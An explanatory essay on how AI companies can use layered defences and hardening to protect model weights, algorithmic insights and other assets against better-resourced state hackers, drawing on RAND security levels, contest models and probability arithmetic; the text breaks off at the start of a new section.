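# Can defence in depth and hardening of high-value targets offset an adversary with larger cyber operations?

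## The attacker, the assets and the test of success

Defence in depth means protecting something with several different safeguards, so that an intruder who beats one still meets the next. Hardening means removing weaknesses and unneeded functions from a system, so that fewer attacks on it can work. Security teams use the two together, and rely on them most when they expect a state intruder, meaning a hacking team that works for a government or takes direction from one. Such a team usually has more people, money and time than the organisation it attacks. How far a well-arranged defence can offset that advantage depends a good deal on what the defender is protecting and what it counts as success.

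AI companies have become the main example of high-value targets facing an adversary with larger cyber operations. An American company with one of the world's most capable models has good reason to expect China's intelligence services to target it. A firm in Paris or Seoul faces the same threat from any intelligence service larger than its own country's, which for some firms includes the American one.

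### What the intruder is after

The asset that gets most attention is a company's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND that drew on interviews with 32 specialists, gives two reasons for starting there. The first is that all the expensive inputs end up in the weights. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but a thief who copies the weights needs only the model's architecture and some computing power to run it. The second is that weights are easier to guard than most secrets, because they take up terabytes and few people at the company ever need to read them in full.

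Algorithmic insights are harder to protect. The methods and know-how that go into building a model sit in code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that they can leak through a conversation or a screen left in view. An intruder might also want to sabotage a rival's model instead of copying it, but theft is better studied and gives the clearest picture of what an attacker has to do.

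### How an intrusion proceeds

The usual description of an intrusion comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin. The paper divides it into seven stages and calls the sequence a kill chain, after a term in American military targeting.

1. Reconnaissance. The intruder chooses its targets and studies them, for instance by searching conference proceedings and mailing lists for names and email addresses.
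2. Weaponisation. It joins an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) to a remote-access tool and packs both into something ordinary, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery. The package reaches the victim. Between 2004 and 2010 Lockheed Martin's response team mostly saw email attachments, websites and USB sticks.
4. Exploitation. The intruder's code runs, either through a flaw in the software or because a user fell for a trick.
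5. Installation. The code leaves a backdoor, which gives the intruder persistence: it can come back tomorrow.
6. Command and control. The infected machine contacts a server outside, and from then on a human operator can type commands inside the network.
7. Actions on objectives. Only now can the intruder do what it came for. It moves from machine to machine, collects data and encrypts it. Then comes exfiltration, the moving of stolen data out of the victim's systems.

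The last stage of stealing model weights is long. The thief has to find the machines that hold the weights, gain read access to them, and get terabytes out without anyone noticing. All of this happens during the dwell time, which is the time between an intruder's first entry and detection, so a shorter dwell time means the thief gets less of it done.

Not every intrusion needs all seven stages. An intruder with a real employee's password can skip the exploit and begin near the end of the list. That happened at Lockheed Martin itself in 2011, a few months after a breach at RSA, the maker of the SecurID login system. Lockheed's staff first took the intruder for a new person in the department. "We almost missed it," its director of cybersecurity said in Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013). By the company's own account, staff caught the intruder in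 time. If so, they stopped the attack at a late stage, after every barrier against entry had failed.

The attacker has to get through every stage it cannot skip, so the defender can stop an attempt by blocking any one of those stages. Hutchins and colleagues matched each stage with actions a defender could take there: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive or destroy. At the exploitation stage, for example, monitoring software on the machine can detect the exploit, a patch can deny it, and memory protection can disrupt it once it has started.

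They also showed how a defender learns from failed attempts. In their illustration, one group makes three attempts in seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and find a zero-day in the package, a software flaw that attackers can use before the maker has a fix for it. In March the group returns with the same exploit but new packaging and delivery servers. The measures that caught it in December no longer work, but a block at a later stage does. By June the defenders have detections and blocks in place from weaponisation through to command and control. The zero-day was the expensive part of the operation, but the group gained little from it because it reused other things that the defenders already recognised.

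Hutchins and colleagues concluded from this that such attackers have "no inherent advantage over defenders". That conclusion is too strong for the present question, because it assumes that attackers must reuse tools and servers to keep intrusions economical, and that defenders benefit from the repetition. A small group has to economise in this way, but the larger the service, the more often it can change everything at once. Defenders therefore benefit least against the kind of attacker considered here.

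The chain also describes only one path, while an attacker can choose among many. RAND listed 38 ways to try to steal model weights, including stolen credentials, compromised suppliers, bribed employees and physical break-ins, and found that in most cases a weakness to just one of them can undo an organisation's security. The defender can block a path by stopping any one step, but has to do this for every path. Spending more on blocking malicious code, for example, does not protect against a bribed engineer.

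### Five grades of attacker and five of protection

"State intruder" can mean anything from a contractor reading diplomats' email to a decade-long programme against a single target. RAND therefore sorted operations into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop operations of the same-numbered grade. Each grade describes a single operation rather than a country, so the same service can run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC2 operation against another.

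| Attacker grade | People | Time | Budget | What it starts with | Matching protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2: can likely thwart most such efforts |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider with far fewer resources | Months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, a job at the company | SL3: can likely thwart them |
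| OC4, standard operations by leading state services | About 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources, including intercepted communications | SL4: can likely thwart most of them |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of them |

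*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out draft requirements for the top grade, using the same figures of 1,000 people and $1 billion as its threat model. It is the work of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with government specialists and security staff from AI companies.

The table's budget for an OC4 operation works out at $100,000 per person for a year, which in a rich country might cover a salary but leaves little for anything else. Somebody else must therefore have already paid for the flaws, implants and listening posts that the team uses. RAND points out that an analyst may estimate that a working attack on the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already owns one pays far less to use it again. Estimates of the cost of breaking into a company are therefore too high when the attacker is a state,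 perhaps by a lot.

According to the last column, a system at SL4 "can likely" stop most of the matching operations, while at SL5 one "could plausibly" claim that it does. No probability is given for "likely", a complaint that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes about companies that cite these levels in their safety policies. The probability matters a great deal once an attacker can try again. If "likely" means a 90% chance of stopping one operation, the chance of stopping all of ten independent attempts is 35%. With a 99% chance per operation, it is 90%. RAND describes the top cyber-capable nations as able to run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, though these would be spread over many targets.

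RAND's experts broadly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed deeply about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others held that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. Both groups included people with relevant experience, and much of the evidence that might resolve the disagreement is secret, so the grades are more useful as shared terms than as measurements.

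### What the larger side has more of

The best-known figure for the imbalance is a headcount. In April 2023 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told a House subcommittee that if all of the bureau's "cyber agents and intel analysts" worked only on China, Chinese hackers would still outnumber them "by at least 50 to 1" (Semafor, *Chinese hackers outnumber FBI agents by at least 50 to 1*). He repeated the comparison at a congressional hearing the following winter (Business Insider, *Chinese hackers would outnumber FBI cyber agents by 50 to 1*, 2024).

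The ratio is less informative than it sounds because Wray did not define "Chinese hackers" or give either total. The hackers might be soldiers, intelligence officers, police, contractors, criminals or all of these. RAND took him to imply more than 175,000 hackers, which would mean about 3,500 people on the FBI's side. If the FBI figure were 1,000, the same ratio would give 50,000 hackers. Wray was also asking for money. The Record's *China's hackers outnumber FBI cyber staff 'at least 50 to 1'* reported a request for 192 more cyber positions, of which 39 were for special agents and intelligence analysts. On RAND's reading, those 39 would have moved the ratio from 50 to 1 to a little over 49 to 1.

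The comparison's omissions are more serious. The FBI mainly investigates intrusions, and Wray's ratio leaves out the security teams, software makers and security vendors that defend American companies. It also omits the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and every allied service. On the Chinese side, it includes people who work on Taiwan, India or Chinese dissidents. An AI company needs to know how many people a service would assign to it, which RAND puts at about 1,000 in the very worst case. A company with 100 security staff would then be outnumbered 10 to 1, which is bad but a smaller disadvantage than 50 to 1.

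Contractors are one reason nobody can accurately count the people working on China's cyber operations. In February 2024 someone posted a large set of internal files from i-Soon, a hacking contractor in Shanghai, on GitHub, including contracts, product brochures and staff chats. When the US Justice Department charged eight of the firm's employees in March 2025, it said that i-Soon had worked for at least 43 bureaus of China's state security and public security ministries, and had billed between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Firms like this let the ministries add capacity without adding staff, so a count of government employees would be too low. But i-Soon's prices for a single inbox fall between RAND's OC2 and OC3 budgets, which are for whole operations. The comparison is therefore rough, and i-Soon may not be typical, but the leak suggests that a good part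 of the large Chinese headcount does cheap, fairly ordinary hacking that a well-run company should be able to resist.

US cyber operations are also large, as older leaks suggest. RAND cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of implants, meaning hidden hardware or software that gives lasting access. Based on reporting about a budget request, it puts the Defense Department's 2020 budget for cyber operations at $3.7 billion or more, with another $2.6 billion for training. OC5 operations are rare because they are expensive. One that cost $1 billion over four years would take about 7% of that operations budget each year, so even the United States could fund only a few at a time from it. Intelligence agencies' separate budgets loosen this limit but don't remove it.

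A large service can keep a stock of zero-days, which may be a bigger advantage than its headcount. OpenSSL, which protects a large share of internet traffic, had 21 high-severity flaws reported in nine years. Capable attackers often find flaws years before anyone reports them, so RAND expects such attackers to hold several unreported ones at any time. Patching can't remove flaws that the maker doesn't know about, but removing unneeded software also removes any unreported flaws in it.

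Patience is harder to quantify. A criminal group needs income soon, whereas an intelligence service can wait for a careless configuration change or a disgruntled employee. RAND states that most intrusions of this kind go undiscovered for years, but the study it cites for this tracked how long zero-days last, not intrusions.

States also have access that no company can match. They can tap telecoms networks, tamper with equipment on its way to a customer, or pressure a supplier that falls under their laws. Eight of RAND's 38 attack routes are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. RAND adds that an organisation finds it significantly harder to defend itself if it is in a country whose own intelligence services use state power against domestic targets. A European firm that rents American servers and worries about American intelligence services faces a milder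 version of this problem.

Scale still has limits. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, observes that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, work around their own secrecy rules, and assemble enough experts for sophisticated attacks at scale. His subject is strategically damaging attacks, where reliability matters more than it does in spying. The shortage of experts would also hold back a campaign of theft, so a service with 100,000 people cannot simply assemble 100 teams of OC5 quality.

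### Four meanings of "offset"

A defender can offset a larger attacker in at least four senses, and a defence that fails in one may do well in another. RAND's experts may disagree partly because they mean different things by "offset". The sections that follow assess each kind of defence in all four senses.

The strictest test of success is prevention, which requires that the attacker never succeed. With any finite number of imperfect layers, some chance of a breach remains, so in practice the test is whether that chance is low enough over the years in which the asset matters. *Defense in Depth* (2019), a mathematical treatment of layering, starts from the level of risk an organisation will tolerate and compares a few strong defences with a larger number of weak ones for the same budget. It is hard for outsiders to verify that a defence has succeeded. Many of the national security experts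 whom RAND consulted said that the vast majority of top-grade state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the absence of a reported theft is weak evidence that none occurred.

Delay means that the attacker succeeds, but later. Its value to the defender depends on how quickly the asset becomes outdated, and AI methods become outdated quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If that pace continued, a thief who obtained a company's methods two years late would need roughly eight times as much computing power as the company for the same result. A two-year delay would be much less useful to a defender protecting the names of its agents, because those names stay sensitive for longer.

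A defender can also aim to make success require so much money or risk so much exposure that the attacker chooses another target. Raising the financial cost does little against a state that has already paid for its tools. The risk of exposure is a stronger deterrent, because each use of a valuable zero-day risks revealing it and losing it for every other operation. A company can pass this test while its country fails it, if the attacker turns to a competitor with a nearly equal model and weaker security.

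The remaining possibility is that the attacker gets in but gains little. It might take an encrypted copy of the weights without the key, a fragment of the file, or a model that the company is about to replace. This test gets less attention than prevention, perhaps because security chiefs don't like to plan for a breach. Yet a defender who cannot keep a large service out may still have the most control here, because the company decides what any one account or machine can reach. If an intruder works for eighteen months and leaves with a model the company has already retired, the defence has failed at prevention but may well have succeeded on the other three tests.

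## Deciding which AI assets to harden first

A company that can't afford strong protection for everything has to choose where to spend. The usual advice is to concentrate on the few assets whose loss would do the most harm. If few people need those assets, the company can also strictly control access to them without slowing everyone else down. Spreading the budget evenly gives every asset a little protection, which may not be enough to hinder a state intruder.

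The main objection is that the attacker can concentrate too, and it has more to concentrate with.

### A worked example

Suppose the attacker has 50 units of resources (staff time, tools and money), and the defender has 10 and must protect 20 assets. The attacker spends all 50 units on the one asset it wants most. Assume the attack succeeds with probability a/(a + kd), where a is what the attacker spends on that asset, d is what the defender spends on it, and k is how much the system's design favours the defender. With k = 10, one unit of defence counts as much as ten units of attack.

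| Defender's spending on that asset | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units (even spreading) | 99% | 91% | 67% |
| 8 units | 86% | 38% | 11% |
| 10 units (the whole budget) | 83% | 33% | 9% |

Concentration does little by itself. If design gives the defender no advantage, moving from an even spread to 8 units only lowers the attacker's chance from 99% to 86%. With a design advantage of k = 10, the same move lowers it from 91% to 38%, and an even better design with the same 8 units lowers it to 11%. The defender's budget caps d at 10 but doesn't limit k. A company can raise k by removing software from the machines that hold an asset, cutting the number of people who can reach it, or taking it off the general network. Those changes cost money and inconvenience researchers, but the attacker can't cancel them just by hiring more people.

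The formula is an assumption, and nobody has measured k for an AI company. Economists call models of this kind Tullock contests, and *A Tullock-contest-based approach for cyber security investments* (Iliaev, Oren and Segev, 2023) applies them to security spending. Real systems respond less smoothly to spending than the formula assumes. One overlooked flaw can undo a large investment, and below some level of protection a skilled team may always get in. The percentages also describe a single attempt, and three independent attempts would raise an 11% chance of success to 30%.

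Concentrating the budget also leaves other assets exposed. After spending 8 units on one asset, the defender has 2 left for the other 19, and with k = 10 the attacker would have a 98% chance of taking any one of those. The attacker would then do better to switch to another asset worth more than about 39% of the main one. With k = 50 throughout, the threshold falls to about 12%. Better protection of the main asset gives the attacker more reason to target the second most valuable asset, so a heavily concentrated budget suits a company with one asset worth far more than the rest.

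### When the attacker chooses among many targets

Mathematicians have studied this kind of problem since 1921, when Émile Borel described what is now called the Colonel Blotto game. Two players divide fixed budgets among several contests without seeing each other's choices, and whoever puts more into a contest wins it. Roberson solved the game for unequal budgets and three or more contests in *The Colonel Blotto game* (2006).

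*The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2008) gives formulas that can be applied to the example. With 10 units against the attacker's 50 and 20 assets to protect, the defender should leave each asset undefended 80% of the time and otherwise give it a random amount between 0 and 5 units. On average, it defends four assets with 2.5 units each, which is also the attacker's average per asset. It wins about half of those four, or 10% of all 20. If it instead put 0.5 units on every asset, the attacker could put 2.5 on each and win them all.

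Even when every asset is worth the same, a much weaker defender does better by giving most of them up. But it must keep secret which four assets it protects, because an attacker that knows will avoid overspending on the other sixteen. A company can't move a secure data centre every week, but it can vary where its staff search for intruders and which systems they audit. Secrecy also has limits, because an attacker with 200 units could match the defender's whole budget on every asset at once.

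In a Blotto game, each side's payoff depends on how many contests it wins, but a thief needs only one copy of the weights. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. When there are many fronts, the defender's payoff is zero even if it has an advantage at each of them, because the effort of defending them all cancels out the benefit. In this model, the defender sometimes surrenders without making any effort.

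*Suicide Terrorism and the Weakest Link* (Arce, Kovenock and Roberson, 2009) models a similar contest between terrorists and a government. Without suicide attacks, the paper's main subject, the model measures the attacker's relative strength as the most the attacker would spend, multiplied by the number of targets and divided by the most the defender would spend. If a thief values the weights as highly as the company does, the company is at a 20 to 1 disadvantage with 20 copies and a 2 to 1 disadvantage with two.

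The formula from the worked example shows how much the number of copies matters. Suppose the 20 assets are copies of the same weights, k = 10, and the defender puts 0.5 units on each. An attacker that spreads its 50 units evenly has a one-in-three chance at each copy. If the attempts are independent, its chance of getting at least one copy is above 99.9%, compared with 91% if it concentrates them all on one copy. If the defender deletes 18 copies and puts 5 units on each of the other two, the attacker's best chance falls to 56%. With one copy and all 10 units on it, the chance is 33%. The defence budget is the same in all three cases, so deleting copies should come before buying more security products.

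### How much to spend on any one asset

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) is the best-known guide to how much a firm should spend on security. It starts with the loss the firm would expect if it added no security, which is the chance of an attack times the chance that it succeeds times the damage in dollars. Each extra dollar of security lowers the chance of success by less than the one before, so the firm should stop when the next dollar would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar. For the two families of formulas the paper examines, the firm should never spend more than about 37% of the expected loss, and often much less.

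In one of their cases, an attack would certainly succeed without new spending, and the expected loss is $400,000. The best amount to spend is $100,000, or 25% of that loss. An attack would still succeed half the time, but any further spending would cost more than it saved. A 50% success rate may be fine for a customer list, but it would be a strange goal for an asset that a foreign intelligence service wants badly enough to try again.

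Several of the model's assumptions fail against such an attacker:

- The firm faces a single threat in a single period. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights, and a service that can keep trying for years, make both assumptions unrealistic.
- Security spending doesn't change the chance of an attack. A state intruder that finds one asset well protected may attack another, or come back with a larger team.
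- Any small sum buys some protection. Much of the protection against states comes in large pieces, such as an isolated facility, and half of one may be nearly useless. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that fixed costs raise the best level of spending as a share of the expected loss.
- The firm is indifferent to risk and the loss is limited. Gordon and Loeb state that they did not intend the model for national assets or catastrophic losses.

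The model also includes only the firm's own loss. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out that private firms are likely to underinvest because they don't bear the full harm that a breach does to national security and competitors. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, the 37% limit would be $370 million based on the company's loss alone and $3.7 billion based on the total loss.

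The 37% figure is therefore a poor ceiling on spending to protect model weights, but the reasoning behind it is still useful. Spending should depend on how much harm the next dollar prevents, which can be small even for a very valuable or very exposed asset. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a firm trying to sell one of its business units, where so many people may know of the plan that even mild protection would cost too much. Where the loss would be catastrophic, a company can instead decide what chance of theft it will tolerate and look for the cheapest design that stays within that limit.

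### Comparing the five assets

The table below compares the main things an AI company has to protect. Most of its entries are judgements and will vary from company to company.

| Asset | Size | Who needs it | Harm from theft or tampering | How fast its value falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Terabytes | Many systems run them; few people need to read them in full | A thief can run and modify the model at once | Within months of release |
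| Algorithmic insights | A few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code | A small team for some, much of the technical staff for others | A rival can build better models for several generations | Weeks to years |
| Training code and data | Code: megabytes. Data: often terabytes | Most of the engineers who train models | Imitation gets cheaper; tampering can affect every later model | Months for code, often longer for private data |
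| Integrity of the model | No fixed size; a harmful change can be tiny | Everyone who can change weights, code or data | Users rely on a model that somebody else has altered | The harm can grow until someone finds the change |
| Compute | Hundreds of thousands of chips in a large cluster | Operators, builders and suppliers | Lost training time, and a possible route to the weights | The harm mostly ends with repair, which may take months |

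Of all AI assets, model weights benefit most from hardening. IAPS calls them "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise terabytes of data or pass them on in conversation. A later section covers how long it would take to exfiltrate them.

Algorithmic insights may be worth more than weights in the long run, because a better training method improves every model that a rival builds afterwards. But the rival needs its own chips, data and engineers to use one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use four traits to judge how easy an insight is to protect: its size, how many people need it, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can infer it from the model's behaviour. Its value to a thief depends partly on how well it transfers to other models and how long it stays useful. They found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. The transformer, the design behind today's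 language models, rests on an idea simple enough to leak in casual conversation.

Weights and insights don't necessarily need equal protection. A company could hold its weights at the fourth of RAND's five security levels and its insights at the second if it thought the weights were the more likely target. Insights that improve a finished model deserve extra care, because a small team could cheaply apply them to a model that anyone can download.

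Training code and training data belong in separate categories. The code for a custom training system might run to tens of thousands of lines, which is only a few megabytes, and it implements many of the company's insights, so the company should protect it much as it protects the insights themselves. Raw text from the web takes up far more space, but a state can collect that for itself. The methods for cleaning the data are likely to be more valuable, as is any material that the company paid experts to write or obtained from customers.

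Integrity means that nobody has secretly changed the model or how it behaves. For instance, an intruder might add a backdoor that makes the model write flawed code for certain users while it behaves normally for everyone else. IAPS's *AI Integrity* argues that this problem gets too little attention given its importance to national security. Controls designed against theft only partly cover it. Limits on outgoing data don't stop an intruder from introducing a small change, and a company that deletes spare copies of its weights still has to let some people alter the training data. To protect integrity, the company needs records of who changed what, a second person's approval for changes, and a way to check that the model in use is the one it tested.

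Compute is different because an intruder can't copy it. The harm comes from sabotage, unauthorised use, or tampering that gives access to the weights. Companies already have a commercial reason to keep their data centres running, so protecting availability needs less dedicated security funding than protecting secrecy or integrity. Hardware design is the exception. IAPS warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation, and that building protection in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. Some spending on compute is therefore urgent even when compute doesn't rank first.

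### How fast stolen weights lose value

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit how long a stolen model is worth having. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It compared models using a score that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

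On that estimate, a thief who copies a leading model on its release day gets about four months' advantage over someone who waits for an open equivalent, and one who copies it two months after release gets about two. So a defence that delays a thief by four months would remove most of this advantage, even if the theft eventually succeeded.

The true gap is probably somewhat longer. Epoch AI counted an open model as caught up if it plausibly matched the older one, and a stricter test gave a gap of six months. Epoch AI also noted that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that companies don't always release their most capable models. The newsletter Interconnects AI adds that such comparisons run models in simple set-ups rather than in the coding tools companies train them to use. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that open models were six to seven months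 behind in cyber capabilities.

An average lag also leaves out some of the value of stolen weights. A thief who takes a model before release also gains the time until the public gets it, and weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them. A model that is good at finding software flaws is just as dangerous after four months, but the theft makes less difference by then because others can download something similar.

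The lag matters in another way for companies behind the frontier. If the best model of a firm in Seoul or Paris is no stronger than one that anyone can download, a foreign service gains little by stealing its weights. That firm should probably put the integrity of its model first, followed by any unusual methods or private data. For a company at the frontier, a reasonable starting order is:

1. the weights of its newest models, especially unreleased ones, together with the controls that stop anyone altering them
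2. a short list of unpublished insights that few people know and that should stay useful for a year or more, with the code that contains them
3. the rest of the training code and the private data
4. compute, apart from hardware protections that have to go in during construction
5. retired models and data that others could easily collect

Weights rank ahead of insights for hardening, even if the insights are worth more. Suppose that losing the weights would do 100 points of harm and losing the main insights 150, and that the attacker spends 50 units on each. Suppose also that k is 50 for the weights but only 2 for the insights, because so many people know them. By the earlier formula, 8 units of defence prevent 89 points of expected harm if spent on the weights, but only 36 if spent on the insights. This assumes the attacker is large enough to pursue both. An attacker that could run only one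 operation would go for the insights anyway, so hardening the weights first would achieve nothing.

### A ranking procedure

A security team could produce its own order in seven steps.

1. List every copy of each asset, including backups, test systems, suppliers' machines and the people who know it. Delete or withdraw whatever nobody needs before spending anything on protection.
2. Record each asset's size, the number of people who need it, the harm from theft, the harm from tampering, and the number of months until its value halves. Keep the two kinds of harm separate, because they often need different controls. Use ranges where nobody knows the figure.
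3. Choose an attacker from RAND's five grades. Estimate its chance of success over the asset's useful life, first with the present defences and then with each proposed improvement. People who have carried out real intrusions should make these estimates, preferably without seeing each other's answers.
4. Multiply the harm by the reduction in that chance, divide by the cost, and sort the proposals. Price each one as a complete package that would work, and include the time that researchers would lose. For any catastrophic loss, set a maximum acceptable chance first and fund whatever meets it.
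5. Keep part of the budget, perhaps a fifth as in the worked example, for basic protection of everything else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that the measures at their two lowest levels put little burden on daily work, so this money should go a long way.
6. Ask a separate group to plan the attacker's next move against the proposed defences. If it finds an easier target of similar value, or an easier way to the same asset, move money there and repeat the exercise.
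7. Do the ranking again before each major training run, and at least every four months while open models keep their present pace. Move the strongest protection to the new model, and start early on anything that takes years to build.

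## Using layers to raise the attacker's costs

Layers can help a small defender because their effects multiply. Suppose an attacker beats any one layer 30% of the time, a failure at any layer ends the attempt, and the layers are independent, meaning that beating one makes the next no easier. An attempt against five layers then succeeds with probability 0.3^5, or about one in 410.

But a large service can try many times. The chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.00243)^1000, or 91%. Two more layers reduce that to 20%. If the attacker then makes 10,000 attempts, the chance rises to 89%. So two more layers roughly offset a tenfold increase in attempts, and the defender can add those layers without growing tenfold.

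### How many layers it takes

Let p be the chance of beating a layer, n the number of layers, and k the factor by which the number of attempts grows. (In the previous section, k stood for the defender's design advantage.) Each attempt succeeds with probability p^n, and the risk over a long campaign depends on that probability times the number of attempts. If attempts grow k-fold, the defender can keep this product unchanged by adding m layers such that k × p^m = 1, so m = ln(k)/ln(1/p).

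| Chance of beating each layer | Extra layers to cancel 10 times as many attempts | Extra layers to cancel 50 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 21.9 | 37.1 |

If the FBI director's ratio of 50 to 1 meant 50 times as many attempts, three or four reasonably effective layers would offset the difference. If each layer stopped only one attempt in ten, a company would need 37 of them, which is more than anyone could run.

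Missile defence follows similar arithmetic but scales worse. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) discusses a model in which the defender divides its interceptors evenly among the incoming missiles. If each interceptor misses 30% of the time and there are five for every missile, 0.243% of the missiles get through, just as with five layers. But each interceptor works only once, so the defender needs ten times as many to hold that rate against ten times as many missiles, and even then ten times as many get through. A software control, such as a check on who may open a file, costs about the same however many attempts the attacker makes. Layers that rely on people are more like interceptors, because if analysts can examine 50 alerts a day and the attacker sets off 500, most go unread.

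Nobody knows the real value of p. Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, asked an organiser of the National Security Agency's Cyber Defense Exercise how many attempts a successful breach took. The organisers didn't collect that figure because recording each attempt would distract the people making them (Slayton, 2017, *Author's Response to Article Review 83*). He also thought the exercises were too artificial to provide good data. The 30% used here is therefore only an illustration, and a company can't use the table to work out its own risk.

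### Faults that defeat several layers at once

The multiplication works only if the layers fail independently. In a common-mode failure, one fault, such as a stolen administrator account, defeats several layers at once. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 finds a fault that opens all seven layers. The risk over 1,000 attempts rises from 20% to 70%. An eighth layer would lower it only to 66%, and no number of extra layers could bring it below 63%, which is the risk from the shared fault alone. Making the shared fault ten times rarer would lower the risk to 27% with seven layers.

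To find such faults, a security team can list everything each layer depends on and look for items that appear more than once.

| What the layers share | How one fault defeats several | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | A thief with one account can change firewall rules, switch off monitoring and grant access to the weights | Give each layer its own administrators, and require two people to approve important changes |
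| Suppliers | One flaw or poisoned update can affect every product from the same supplier | Buy neighbouring layers from different suppliers, and check that their products don't contain the same software library |
| Keys and logins | An intruder who controls the company's sign-on system can pass as any employee | Keep the keys that decrypt the weights outside the sign-on system used for email and code |
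| Hardware | Whoever controls a server can usually blind the monitoring software on it | Put monitoring and key storage on separate machines, with chips or firmware from another maker |

Separation has drawbacks. Two brands of firewall need two sets of patches and staff who know both, and an overstretched team may set both up badly. A small company should probably separate its administrators and keys first, since that requires fewer new products.

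An extra layer can also add weaknesses, because most security products are software that an attacker can exploit, often with wide access to the network. In the example, an eighth layer prevents about one successful break-in per 6,500 attempts. If the product lets attackers past all the other layers more often than that, the company is safer without it. A second layer prevents about one successful break-in per five attempts, so it can have many more faults and still be worth adding.

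A recent attack on SonicWall's SMA 1000, an appliance that gives staff remote access to a company network, shows both how layers can fail and how they can make an attack harder. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the zero-days that attackers used in 2025, describes a three-step exploit for the appliance. The attacker obtains an administrator's session, runs commands by sending the appliance a forged data object, and then takes full control through an internal service that outsiders can't reach directly. SonicWall had already patched the flaws used in the first two steps, so the attacker needed only one zero-day against an owner who hadn't installed the patches. Against an up-to-date appliance, the attacker would have needed new flaws for those two steps as well.

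### Attackers who keep their gains and learn

The arithmetic also assumes that a failed attempt sends the attacker back to the start, in which case getting through seven layers takes about 4,600 attempts on average. If the attacker can instead hold its position after beating a layer and keep trying the next one from there, it needs about 3.3 tries per layer, or 23 in all. Each extra layer then adds 3.3 tries to the total instead of multiplying it by 3.3. Most of the benefit of layering therefore depends on defenders noticing a partial break-in and removing the intruder.

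Attackers also learn between attempts. If a team studies its failures and learns to beat each layer 50% of the time, one attempt in 128 gets through all seven layers, and the defender would need about 12 layers to restore the original odds. A defender can make some of this knowledge useless by replacing keys and rebuilding machines between attempts. But a large service probably differs from a small one more in skill and preparation than in the number of attempts, so the formula understates how many extra layers a defender needs against a large one.

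### Comparing costs with value

Defences cost money too, so their value depends on more than how much they raise the attacker's costs. Scholars lean towards the view that cyberspace favours the attacker, though *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds no consensus. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that the question has no general answer. She proposes comparing the attacker's net benefit from a particular operation with the defender's net benefit from defence. The result depends on who the two sides are, what each wants, and how well each manages complicated technology.

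Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the American-Israeli worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant in 2010. She estimates that the attack cost hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran's defence tens of millions, a ratio of roughly ten to one. The attack set the nuclear programme back by less than three months. But she also estimates that both sides valued the programme at around $10 billion a year, which would make a three-month delay worth up to $2.5 billion, several times what the operation cost. The higher cost of attacking did not deter the two states, and by their own valuation the attack may have been worth the money.

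An AI company shouldn't expect even that cost ratio. The attackers' largest expense was intelligence about how the centrifuges worked. Much of it wasn't stored on any computer, and human spies had to collect it. Stealing model weights requires no comparable knowledge of physical machinery, and Slayton considers breaking into information networks much cheaper than sabotaging equipment. But she also argues that much of the attacker's apparent advantage comes from defenders' poor management. A well-run small team can reduce that advantage without matching the attacker's budget.

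### What happens when both sides spend more

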